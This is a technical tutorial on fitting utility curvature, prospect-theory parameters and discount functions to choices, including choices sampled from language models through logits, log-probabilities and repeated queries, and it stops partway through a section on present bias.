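# Estimating utility curvature and discount rates from language-model choices

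## What it means to fit risk and time preferences to choices

Risk preferences describe how a chooser trades the size of a reward against its certainty, and time preferences describe how the chooser trades size against delay. Economists cannot observe either directly, so they infer them from choices. They assume the chooser ranks options by a utility function, a formula that turns each option into a single number and contains one or a few unknown quantities, called parameters. They then find the parameter values that make the observed choices most likely, and call the result a structural estimate.

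Researchers developed the method to study people in laboratories and surveys. They now apply it to large language models, partly because these models already negotiate for clients, prepare information that shapes lending and advise households on saving, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Instructions for these jobs rarely specify how much risk to accept or how long to wait, so a model's choices on these matters look like preferences to an outside observer.

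### Why a count of safe choices is not enough

The simplest measure of risk aversion is the share of choices that go to the safe option, but this share depends on the options offered as well as on the chooser's preferences. Suppose somebody values a 50% chance of $100 (and otherwise nothing) at exactly $40. She will always choose a sure payment of $45, $50 or $55 over the gamble, but never one of $25, $30 or $35, so her score can go from 100% to 0% without any change in her preferences. Counting how often someone waits for a later payment has the same problem, because the count depends on how much extra the later payment offers.

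A structural estimate tries to extract something that carries over from one menu to the next. For risk, the usual starting point is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, utility:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the payment and r is the CRRA coefficient. At r = 1 the natural logarithm replaces the formula. At r = 0 utility is a straight line, so every extra dollar adds the same amount and the chooser cares only about the average payoff. When r is above 0 the line bends, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) uses the same convention for this bend, called utility curvature, and illustrates it with a choice between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Both options average $50, so a chooser with r above 0 takes the sure $50 and one with r below 0 takes the gamble.

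Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, values a gamble at the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the chooser who is indifferent between $40 and the gamble, this means

40^(1−r) = 0.5 × 100^(1−r)

Dividing both sides by 100^(1−r) gives 0.4^(1−r) = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives 1−r = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, about 0.756, so r is about 0.24. Since 0.5^(1/(1−r)) = 0.4, the same person should value a 25% chance of $100 at 0.4² × $100 = $16. If she values it at $25 instead, something in the model is wrong.

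Notation varies across the original papers, so it helps to check it first. In *Behavioral Econometrics for Psychologists*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2007) write utility as x^r, so r equals one minus the CRRA coefficient, and a higher r means less risk aversion.

### Price lists and indifference points

The $40 in the example is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser finds as good as a gamble. It is one kind of indifference point. Experimenters usually find indifference points with a price list, in which each row offers a choice between two options. One option stays the same, or nearly so, while the other improves from row to row. The indifference point lies between the last row before the chooser switches options and the first row after.

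The best-known list for risk, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), has ten rows. Option A, the safe choice, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last, which makes B increasingly attractive. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A in the first four rows and B in the rest. Five safe choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41, a range that includes the 0.24 from the worked example, and six imply an r between 0.41 and 0.68. The number of safe choices is informative about r here only because the payoffs in each row are known and the count can be converted using a utility function.

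Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured certainty equivalents more finely. Their computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, then beside seven more spaced closely around the point where the participant had switched between the gamble and the sure amount. They took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest amount rejected as the certainty equivalent. Lists for time preferences work the same way. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) gave participants 20 choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, with the implied interest rate rising down the list.

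### Finding the most likely parameters

Real choosers waver. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes task, 28 of 212 participants returned to the safe option after having switched to the risky one, and no value of r alone can produce that sequence. Structural models therefore add noise. A common version makes the probability of the safe choice depend on the gap in expected utility (EU):

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [EU(safe) − EU(risky)]))

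The scale κ determines how strongly the gap affects the choice. Each option is chosen about half the time when κ is near zero, and the better option is chosen almost every time when κ is very large.

To estimate r, the analyst tries different values. For each one, the analyst computes the expected utility of each option, converts the differences in expected utility into choice probabilities, and multiplies the probabilities of the choices the person made. The product is the likelihood, although in practice software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The value of r with the highest likelihood is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

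Suppose a chooser is offered a choice between a sure $45 and a 50% chance of $100 ten times, and takes the $45 seven times. Put utility on a scale where $0 is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1, and set κ to 10. The formula predicts the safe choice 38% of the time with r = 0 and 61% with r = 0.24. Seven safe choices in ten are about seven times as likely with r = 0.24 as with r = 0. The best fit is r = 0.33, which gives a predicted share of exactly 70%. But if κ is 5, r = 0.50 fits equally well. Even unlimited repetitions of this menu could not distinguish a noisy, very risk-averse chooser from a steadier, mildly risk-averse one, so economists say that r and κ are not separately identified. Adding menus with sure amounts well above and below $45 would make it possible to estimate both.

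In the 2007 guide, Andersen and colleagues ran this kind of estimation on 158 students who each faced 60 pairs of lotteries. Their estimate of r, converted to the present notation, was about 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27.

This method can fail when risk aversion is high. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, showed that in the standard noisy model the riskier gamble can become more likely to be chosen as risk aversion rises. This happens because CRRA utility differences can shrink towards zero as r grows, so that noise largely determines the choice. Suppose the choice is between a sure $40 and an even chance of $20 or $100, with the CRRA formula as written above and κ at 500. The predicted probability of choosing the gamble rises from 8% at r = 2 to 46% at r = 3, even though a more risk-averse chooser should like the gamble less.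 A chooser who gambles in nearly half of such cases could therefore be either moderately or extremely risk averse.

### Prospect theory

In expected utility, curvature is the only source of risk aversion. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, adds two others. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily, and they distort probabilities. The value function is

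v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

where α plays the part that 1−r plays in CRRA and λ is the extra weight on losses. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1−p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ = 1, the weight w(p) equals the probability p. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth w(p)v(x). If it pays a smaller gain z instead of nothing, it is worth w(p)v(x) + (1−w(p))v(z). The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that has the same value.

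Tversky and Kahneman fitted a version of the theory separately to each of 25 graduate students. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The table compares the students' median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100 with those the two theories imply.

| Chance of $100 | Expected utility, r = 0.24 | Prospect theory, α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 | Median of the students |
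|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $10 | $14 |
| 25% | $16 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $40 | $37 | $36 |
| 75% | $68 | $53 | $52 |
| 95% | $93 | $77 | $78 |

No single value of r fits the second column. Any r above 0 puts every certainty equivalent below the gamble's average payoff, but the students valued a 5% chance of $100 at nearly three times its average. They were risk seeking at that end of the list and risk averse at the other. In this account, most of the caution at 50% comes from probability weighting, since the curve with an α of 0.88 is nearly straight.

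The comparison also shows that the range of gambles limits what can be estimated. When every gamble offers a 50% chance, both theories fit. The $40 chooser could have r = 0.24 and undistorted probabilities, or α = 0.88 and a decision weight of 0.45 on an even chance. Only choices at other probabilities can distinguish the two. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) showed by simulation that changes in utility curvature hardly affect predicted choices when the range of payoffs is narrow, nor do changes in probability weighting when the range of probabilities is narrow. The loss parameter λ can be identified only from gambles that mix gains and losses.

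Even with mixed gambles, the estimate of λ depends on where the analyst puts the reference point. When Andersen and colleagues used the experiment's own framing of gains and losses, they estimated λ below 1, so losses counted for less than gains. When they let the reference point vary, a reference point of $4.50 per choice fitted the data best, and the estimate of λ was 2.72.

### Three ways to discount the future

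Models of time preference multiply the utility of a delayed payment by a discount function D(t), which starts at 1 and falls with the delay t. A chooser is indifferent between x now and y after t years when u(x) = D(t) × u(y). Three forms of D(t) recur in the literature:

- Exponential: D(t) = δ^t, where the discount factor δ equals 1/(1+ρ) and ρ is the yearly discount rate.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience.
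- Beta–delta, or quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later date, where the present-bias factor β is usually below 1.

Under exponential discounting, the relative weight on two dates depends only on the gap between them, as Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) derive in *Measuring Time Preferences*. Somebody who prefers $100 today to $110 in a month must then also prefer $100 in twelve months to $110 in thirteen. Many people choose the $110 in the second case, which the other two forms allow. Cheung (2024) plots this contrast in an encyclopedia entry. Under exponential discounting the larger, later reward is either always or never the better one, while under the other two forms the preference can switch as the sooner payment approaches. In the beta–delta form, β applies an extra penalty to every payment that is not immediate. If both payments lie in the future, β multiplies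 both and cancels, so it can be estimated only from choices with an immediate option.

As with risk, different models can fit the same indifference point. Suppose a chooser with linear utility finds $100 now as good as $120 in a year. An exponential model with ρ = 0.20 fits this choice, as do a hyperbolic model with k = 0.20 and a beta–delta model with β = 0.90 and δ = 0.93. These models give a payment ten years away weights of 0.16, 0.33 and roughly 0.42, respectively, so an experiment has to vary the delay to tell them apart.

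The straight-line assumption in that example can make the estimated discount rate too high. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, found significantly lower discount rates in Danish adults when they also measured risk aversion.

### Putting the choice to a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the software draws the next token from these probabilities. Before applying softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, τ. If the logit on "A" is one unit above the logit on "B" and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model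 answers A 73% of the time at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.5 and 62% at τ = 2.

Buchanan and Foster use this method with language models. Their example prompt offers two portfolios, A with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B with 12% and 20%, and asks for only the letter. Because the answer is a single token, its logits determine the probability of each choice through softmax, which has the same form as the noisy choice rule above. They read the logits from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. For closed models, they repeat the question and fit the answers by maximum likelihood, as they would with people. Because the model answers immediately, the procedure doesn't measure what the model might conclude after reasoning in writing.

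Portfolios described by mean and spread need a different utility function. Buchanan and Foster use a quadratic one, V = μ − bR, where μ is the expected return, R is the second moment of returns (the variance plus the squared mean) and b is the quadratic risk coefficient. With returns as decimals, the two portfolios in the example have equal value when b is about 1.7, and a more cautious chooser takes A. Buchanan and Foster make V linear in b to avoid the flaw that Apesteguia and Ballester found.

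Other studies use only sampled answers. In an early example, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1. To measure time preferences, they had the model choose between various amounts now and $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years. The indifference point was the immediate amount that the model chose half the time. They then fitted the hyperbolic curve to these points, and the prospect-theory functions to certainty equivalents from gambles.

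No one pays the model, so its choices are all hypothetical. Judging by studies of people, this seems harmless for time preferences. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found mostly the same answers with real and hypothetical money, in a laboratory in Spain and in villages in Nigeria. But it does matter for risk preferences. When Holt and Laury multiplied their payoffs by 20 but kept them hypothetical, 15% of participants made seven or more safe choices, about the same share as at low real stakes. When they paid the larger sums in cash, 39% did. A language model's risk aversion is therefore best compared with that of people making hypothetical choices.

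### Recovery and description

Software will return a value of r or ρ for almost any set of choices, including incoherent ones, so an estimate from a language model raises two questions. The first is whether the procedure can recover the parameters, so that a chooser with r = 0.24 would get an estimate of about 0.24 from these menus and this noise model. The second is whether the parameters describe the language model's choices well enough to predict what it does when the amounts, wording or order of the options change.

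A good fit does not guarantee either recovery or description. Cueva simulated choosers who obeyed expected utility, then used two common statistical criteria, AIC and BIC, to choose between that theory and a rival with probability weighting and the same number of parameters. The criteria picked the true theory in only 48% of the simulations, because the rival was flexible enough to imitate it. Recovery is easier with language models than with people, since a researcher can repeat a question without limit and sometimes read the choice probabilities directly. But repetition does not make the theory a better description of the model's choices. If a model tends to choose whichever portfolio is labelled A, more samples will measure that habit very precisely, and an analyst who fits only r may report it as risk aversion.

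## Treating token probabilities and repeated samples as random choice

Economists use a random utility model to describe choices that vary when a question is repeated. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. In a short proof that uses no economics, Buchanan and Foster show that a language model that samples its answer through softmax fits this description exactly.

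### From softmax to random utility

Let u_i be the logit on token i. Add to each logit a shock τε_i, where τ is the temperature and ε_i is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Then pick the token with the largest total:

U_i = u_i + τε_i

To find how often token i wins, turn each total into a waiting time, T_i = exp(−U_i/τ), so that the largest total has the shortest wait. If ε is a Gumbel draw, e^(−ε) follows the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for a random event such as a radioactive decay. T_i is then exponential too, with rate exp(u_i/τ). When several such clocks run at once, the chance that a given clock rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Therefore

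P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

which is softmax. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 win 67%, 24% and 9% of the time at τ = 1. At τ = 2 the shocks are twice as large, and the shares move closer together, to 51%, 31% and 19%.

For two answer labels the formula reduces to

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/τ

All other tokens drop out, so an analyst can rescale the two label probabilities to sum to one. Some software excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, which breaks the formula, so Buchanan and Foster turn that setting off. Some vocabularies also contain several versions of a label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, so the analyst has to add up their probabilities.

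In studies of people, the shock stands for everything the economist doesn't observe, so its distribution is a guess. The distribution is known for a language model because the sampling software creates the shock. But the proof works for any logits. A model that ignored the payoffs and always added one unit to the logit for "A" would also have an exact random utility representation, in which utility depends only on the option's letter.

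### Where the economics comes in

To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that

u_i = κV_i + ζ

Here V_i is the economic utility of the option behind label i. The shift ζ can differ between prompts but is the same for every token within a prompt, so subtracting one logit from another cancels it. The scale κ must be the same in every prompt. A language model's architecture does not guarantee any of these assumptions.

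Two menus illustrate the assumption's effect for a model with the quadratic utility V = μ − bR from the previous section, with returns as decimals, b = 1 and κ = 100. The first menu is the earlier example, which offers a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation against one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. The second offers the same 5% portfolio against one with an 8% return and a 25% standard deviation.

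| Menu | Extra return of the riskier option | Extra R | Logit gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% return, 20% spread | 0.07 | 0.0419 | 2.81 |
| 8% return, 25% spread | 0.03 | 0.0564 | −2.64 |

Each gap equals κ times the extra return minus κb times the extra R. Solving the two equations gives κ = 100 and b = 1. Suppose instead that κ is only 50 in the second menu, perhaps because its wording is less familiar to the model. The gap there shrinks to −1.32, and the same calculation gives b = 0.83, a sixth lower, even though the model's attitude to risk has not changed.

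Wording can also break the assumption by raising only one option's logit. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms and estimated the value of each feature in Hong Kong dollars from their choices. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated value of access to the hotel's club was HK$1,874 when the prompt mentioned the breakfast and evening cocktails served there, and HK$864 when it mentioned only access. Some of that difference may be a sensible response to information about the club, but a feature's estimated value also depends partly on how many words the prompt uses to describe it.

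### Two estimators

If the logits are visible, estimation is a regression. For menu j, let Δu_j be the logit on A minus the logit on B, and ΔV_j the matching difference in utility:

Δu_j = c + κΔV_j + η_j

The constant c is any bonus that label A gets for its name or position, and η_j is the residual. With quadratic utility, κΔV_j equals κΔμ_j − κbΔR_j, so κ and b can be estimated by ordinary least squares on the return difference Δμ_j and on ΔR_j. The slope on Δμ_j is κ, and dividing the slope on ΔR_j by −κ gives b. CRRA utility is not linear in r, so the analyst runs the regression for many values of r and keeps the value with the smallest sum of squared errors.

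If only answers are visible, let n_j be the number of valid answers to menu j and Y_j the number that pick A. The model predicts

p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + κΔV_j)/τ))

and the estimates are the values that maximise the grouped binomial log-likelihood

Σ_j [Y_j ln p_j + (n_j − Y_j) ln(1 − p_j)]

The temperature τ enters only as a divisor. If c, κ and τ all double, every p_j stays the same, so the analyst can estimate only κ/τ from samples, not κ itself, unless τ is known. This doesn't affect b or r, which depend on how the model trades one attribute against another. It does affect claims that one model is more decisive than another, because a hidden difference in temperature would look the same as a difference in κ.

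κ measures logits per unit of utility, so even when it is known, its size depends on whether returns are in decimals or percentages. Under CRRA, the unit of utility also changes with r, so comparing κ between two models with different r means little unless the analyst first puts their utilities on a common scale.

### Temperature zero

At τ = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so a hundred repeats give the same answer and reveal the sign of the logit gap but not its size. In the two-menu example, the model would always take the riskier portfolio in the first menu and the safer one in the second. The first answer shows that b is below 1.67, and the second shows that it is above 0.53. A third menu with a different trade-off could narrow that range, but more repeats cannot.

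Reusens and colleagues fit a logit model to answers given at temperature zero about 240 different pairs of rooms. They attribute the noise to unobserved variation from one pair to the next. This is a workable reading, but the scale then measures how badly the utility function fits across pairs, not how much the model's answers would vary if it were asked the same question again. Estimation can also fail. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the cheaper room every time. Larger coefficients then always fit better, so the likelihood has no maximum and the coefficients can't be estimated. In less extreme cases the dollar values are still usable, because each is a ratio of two coefficients and the scale cancels. Ten further runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave broadly similar values, with the widest spread for Llama. Reusens and colleagues left out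 the GPT-5 family because it does not accept a temperature of zero.

### What repetition adds

A hundred samples of one prompt estimate one probability, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. As the previous section showed, even a perfect estimate of that probability cannot separate r from κ. To identify r, the menus must differ in how much extra R they offer per unit of extra return. If they all offered the same amount, the two slopes could not be told apart. Buchanan and Foster therefore choose menus with an algorithm that makes the differences in return and in R as informative as possible.

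Repeats also look like more evidence than they are. Suppose the utility function misses each menu's true log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. Near even odds, n draws measure the log-odds of a menu with a variance of about 4/n. With 1,000 queries to spend, compare two designs for estimating the average log-odds over all menus of this kind:

| Design | Variance per menu | True standard error | If all 1,000 answers count as independent |
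|---|---|---|---|
| 10 menus, 100 draws each | 0.25 + 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 100 menus, 10 draws each | 0.25 + 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The same number of queries gives half the error when they are used on new menus. The usual calculation doesn't reflect this because it treats a hundred answers to one menu as independent evidence about preferences, although they all share that menu's misfit. The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors by menu, or to resample whole menus with all their draws when computing the uncertainty. A menu and its relabelled copy belong in the same cluster. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster compute standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood. This method assumes that the utility function is right, so the standard errors are probably too small wherever it is wrong.

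When logits are visible, the same prompt produces the same logits, so the residual η_j contains no sampling noise. It is the part of the logit gap that the utility function does not explain, and Buchanan and Foster treat it as a sign of misspecification. For example, if the residuals grow with the stakes, the utility curve has the wrong shape or κ is not constant. A standard error from this regression indicates how much the estimate might change with other menus of the same kind.

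### Log-probabilities in place of sampled answers

Some providers hide the logits but return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. The difference between the log-probabilities of A and B is the logit gap divided by τ, so at τ = 1 it can be used directly in the regression. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used log-probabilities to study which of two moral violations a model judges worse. The commercial providers returned them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, but the two answer labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. The team had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide log-probabilities.

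Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, measured how much sampling researchers avoid by using token probabilities instead of counting choices. They asked GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices for one brand. The model usually wrote a few words, which varied between runs, before naming a brand. Sun and Zhang recorded both the brand and the token probabilities at the point where the model named it. They proved that at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling, the average of these probabilities converges to the same value as the share of choices, and its variance is never larger.

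In the study's data, the variance was about 24 times smaller with probabilities than with sampled choices. Estimating the price coefficient to within 10% of its full-sample value with 95% confidence took 5 runs per price with probabilities and 93 with choices. With GPT-5.2, the reduction was only about sixfold. When the label is the first token, no earlier words can vary, so one query gives the whole probability.

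Token probabilities can replace repeated samples only if they are read directly from the model's output. When Sun and Zhang asked the model to state its choice probabilities, the resulting demand curve differed markedly from the one its choices produced. At temperatures other than 1, the software draws the words before the choice from a changed distribution, which can bias even the probabilities recorded at the end.

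### Models that reason before answering

The probability of the answer token is a poor measure of preference when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by then. Suppose 70 of 100 reasoning texts conclude in favour of A, and the label follows the conclusion with probability 0.999. The logit gap at the answer is then +6.9 in 70 cases and −6.9 in 30, but the log-odds of choosing A over all the texts are only 0.85. An analyst who read the gap from a single text would estimate a preference about eight times too strong, or one with the wrong sign.

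When a model reasons before choosing, its choice probability is an average over the texts it could write, which can be estimated by sampling many complete answers. Log-probabilities help very little here, because the advantage Sun and Zhang describe disappears when the preceding words determine the choice. The exact link with random utility also no longer holds, since temperature acts on every word of the reasoning and halving it need not double the log-odds of the final choice. Fitting a logit curve therefore requires an assumption about the model, as it does for people.

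Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off reasoning in all five models. They cite evidence that models reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate before answering, so an estimate based on first tokens may not apply when the same model works through a real financial decision.

### Mirrored menus

Many models favour an option for its label or its place in the list. To remove this position bias, researchers show each menu twice, the second time with the two options swapped. If label A carries a bonus c, the two logit gaps are

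original: c + κΔV, mirrored: c − κΔV

Half the difference between the two gaps is κΔV, and half their sum is c. For example, gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 imply a preference of 0.5 for the option first labelled A and a bonus of 1.0 for label A itself. This works even if the bonus differs between menus, as long as it is the same in both versions of each menu.

The averaging has to be done on logits rather than choice shares. Suppose the preference is again 0.5, so that without bias the model would choose the option 62% of the time, but the bonus is 4. The model then picks the option 99% of the time under label A and 3% of the time under label B. These shares average 51%, which looks like indifference. With sampled answers, it is therefore better to keep both versions in the likelihood and estimate c. A strong bonus still means that this requires many samples, because nearly every answer is the same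 and the rare exceptions provide most of the information.

Mirroring cannot correct a bias that changes the trade-off itself. If a model applies b = 0.5 to the option listed first and b = 1.5 to the one listed second, the half-difference gives b = 1, which describes neither. Wasson and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested five models' moral choices on six sets of violations, each in both orders. In 26 of the 30 cases, swapping the order changed the model's ranking of moral principles, or the way its choices failed to form one. Averaging the probabilities over all sets and orders gave a clear ranking for four of the five models, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. It makes sense to fit each order separately before combining them, and to report both estimates if they differ.

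### When a higher r predicts more gambling

CRRA utility also causes a problem in a logit model. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate it with a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. A chooser with r of about 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone more risk averse prefers the $5, so the probability of gambling should fall steadily as r rises. The second column of the table gives the logit model's predictions with κ = 1. The other two columns show remedies discussed below.

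| r | Logit with CRRA | Contextual scaling | Random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 54% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 39% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 48% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The logit probability is lowest at r = 0.75 and then climbs back towards one half, because the difference in utility between the options is clearly negative at r = 0.75 and then moves towards zero, as the previous section described. The probability would be monotone in r only if the utility difference were too. Apesteguia and Ballester show that this reversal happens for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can rank, unless one of them is better for everybody.

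A model that gambles 25% of the time could therefore have r = 0.50 or r = 1.15. The predicted frequency is lowest at r = 0.75, where it is 22%, and it can fall further only if κ rises. If the prompt gives the same amounts in cents and κ stays at 1, this turning point falls to about 0.34. Re-estimating κ corrects for a uniform change of units, but a single κ cannot correct for a set of menus that mixes small and large stakes.

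Discount rates have the same problem, but only when both payments lie in the future, and it seldom matters in practice. Apesteguia and Ballester calculate that for typical experimental payments one month and 25 months away, the turning point is never below a yearly rate of 425%. That minimum drops to 24%, which is close to ordinary estimates, when the sooner payment is five years away and the gap is still two years. Researchers can ask a language model about distant dates as easily as near ones, so they need to watch for this when designing questions.

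### Remedies

A random-parameter model puts the noise on r. For each choice the chooser draws a value of r around a typical one, then takes whichever option is better at that value. Each menu has a cutoff r* at which the options are equally good, and with logistic noise the probability of gambling is

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r* − r)))

where θ measures how tightly the draws cluster. The last column of the table uses θ = 2.5 and the exact cutoff of 0.185. The probability always falls as r rises. Because such a chooser never takes an option that is worse at every r, Apesteguia and Ballester add a small chance of a slip. On Danish survey choices this model gave an r of 0.75, against 0.66 with the usual logit.

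A language model's sampling noise acts on the logits, so drawing a new r for each choice does not describe how the software works. The formula is still usable. It implies log-odds of θ(r* − r), which are linear in the cutoff r*, and an analyst who can see the logits can check whether the differences between them fit that line.

Contextual scaling, which the economist Nathaniel Wilcox proposed, divides the utility difference by the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes in the menu. This stops the difference from vanishing, as the third column shows with κ = 5. But the number of logits per unit of utility then depends on the menu, so κ is in effect no longer constant. Even with this scaling, Apesteguia and Ballester found a pair of gambles with five possible outcomes for which the probability of taking the riskier one rises between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9.

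Another approach is to pick a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter, as Buchanan and Foster do. With V = μ − bR, the difference between two options is Δμ − bΔR, so a higher b always makes the option with the larger R less attractive relative to the other. But the underlying utility function, x − bx², is awkward because it turns down at x = 1/(2b). With b = 1.7, utility falls as returns rise above 29%. For studies that ask about sure amounts and gambles, a simpler fix is to replace a gamble's expected utility with its certainty equivalent, which falls steadily as r rises while the sure amount stays the same. This fix fails when both options are gambles with the same worst outcome.

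Random-parameter models extend to choices that involve both risk and delay. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) lets r and the discount rate vary together and reports a better fit to human choices than the usual logit, with or without Wilcox's correction. An earlier version, *Random models for the joint treatment of risk and time preferences* (Apesteguía, Ballester and Gutiérrez, 2019), warns against drawing the two independently. With independent draws, a sufficiently risk-averse chooser would almost surely take any earlier payment over any later one, whatever their sizes, because curvature affects how a chooser weighs amounts at different dates as well as amounts at risk.

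## How curved utility distorts the estimated discount rate

Suppose a chooser finds x now exactly as good as y after t years. With exponential discounting this means u(x) = u(y)/(1+ρ)^t. Substituting CRRA utility with r below 1 and rearranging gives

(1+ρ)^t = (y/x)^(1−r)

The right-hand side is the utility of y divided by the utility of x. An analyst who assumes r = 0 uses the ratio of the money amounts, y/x, instead. If r is between 0 and 1, y/x is larger than the utility ratio, so the estimate of ρ is too high.

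Suppose a chooser is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year. With linear utility (r = 0), ρ is 25%. But if r is 0.24, as for the earlier chooser who valued a 50% chance of $100 at $40, then $125 brings 18% more utility than $100, so ρ is 18%. If r is 0.74, ρ is 6%. All three pairs of r and ρ fit the choice exactly.

Cohen and colleagues derive the same relationship in logarithms:

ln(1+ρ) = (1−r) × ln(y/x) / t

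Discounting and risk aversion are substitutes in the sense that either can explain why the chooser demands a larger payment for waiting. Assuming linear utility multiplies the estimated logarithmic discount rate by 1/(1−r), which is 1.3 at r = 0.24, nearly 4 at r = 0.74 and 10 at r = 0.9. If r is negative, the estimate is too low.

The problem also arises with utility functions other than CRRA. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that for any family of utility functions ordered by curvature, the discount rate that makes a chooser indifferent between two dated payments falls as curvature rises. In their example, one person has r = 0.95 and a yearly discount rate of about 10%, and another has r = 0 and a rate of about 11%. Both value a payment as an addition to $100 they already have. Offered $71.50 now or $80 in a year, the first person takes the $71.50 and the second waits for the $80. An analyst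 who assumed linear utility for both would wrongly conclude that the first person has the higher discount rate.

Under exponential discounting with CRRA utility, ignoring utility curvature changes the estimated discount rate but leaves the discount curve exponential. Under hyperbolic discounting, it also changes the curve's shape. For example, a chooser with a discount parameter of k = 0.2 per year and a CRRA coefficient of r = 0.5 is indifferent between $100 now, $144 in one year and $900 in ten years. If we assume linear utility, the one-year amount implies k = 0.44 and the ten-year amount implies k = 0.80, so no single k fits both.

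Errors in r also carry over into ρ. In the earlier example of ten choices from a single menu, r could be 0.33 or 0.50 depending on the assumed scale κ. The same $125 then implies a discount rate of 16% or 12%, respectively. Estimating r and ρ together at least lets the standard error of ρ reflect the uncertainty about r.

### Larger stakes do not separate r from ρ

With pure power utility, offering larger sums doesn't reveal the curvature, because only the ratio y/x enters the formula. Someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year is also indifferent between $10,000 now and $12,500 in a year, whether r is 0, 0.24 or 0.74. Varying the delay doesn't reveal it either, because choices between single dated payments identify only ln(1+ρ)/(1−r). All pairs of r and ρ that give the same value of this expression have the same likelihood.

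*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves a related result for people who make a series of choices over time. If the utility function is unrestricted, then for any β and δ, some utility function reproduces the choice probabilities exactly.

The usual solution is to add choices between gambles that pay out immediately, because these choices depend on the curvature r but not on the discount rate ρ. Apesteguia and colleagues show that two suitable gamble menus and three time menus are enough to identify all five parameters of their random-parameter model.

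### Present bias and the front-end delay

In the beta–delta model, indifference between x now and y after t years gives

βδ^t = (x/y)^(1−r)

Even if r is known, this single equation has two unknowns, β and δ. With linear utility, indifference between $100 now and $125 in a year means that βδ = 0.8. That fits β = 0.96 and δ = 0.833, β = 1 and δ = 0.8, or β = 0.8 and δ = 1.

A choice between a reward today and a later one identifies only the product βδ^t for that delay. An analyst could ask about delays of one and two years and divide the two-year product by the one-year product to get δ. But this compares waits of different lengths, and people often discount less over a long wait than over the same wait split into parts. Someone who does this could appear to have a β below 1 without giving the present any special weight.

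A front-end delay avoids this by moving both payments into the future and keeping the gap between them the same. β then cancels, leaving δ^t = (x/y)^(1−r). Comparing this choice with one that starts today gives β. Three indifferences are therefore enough for all three parameters:

- $40 for certain is as good as a 50% chance of $100, so r = 0.24.
- $100 now is as good as $125 in a year, so βδ = 0.8^(1−r).
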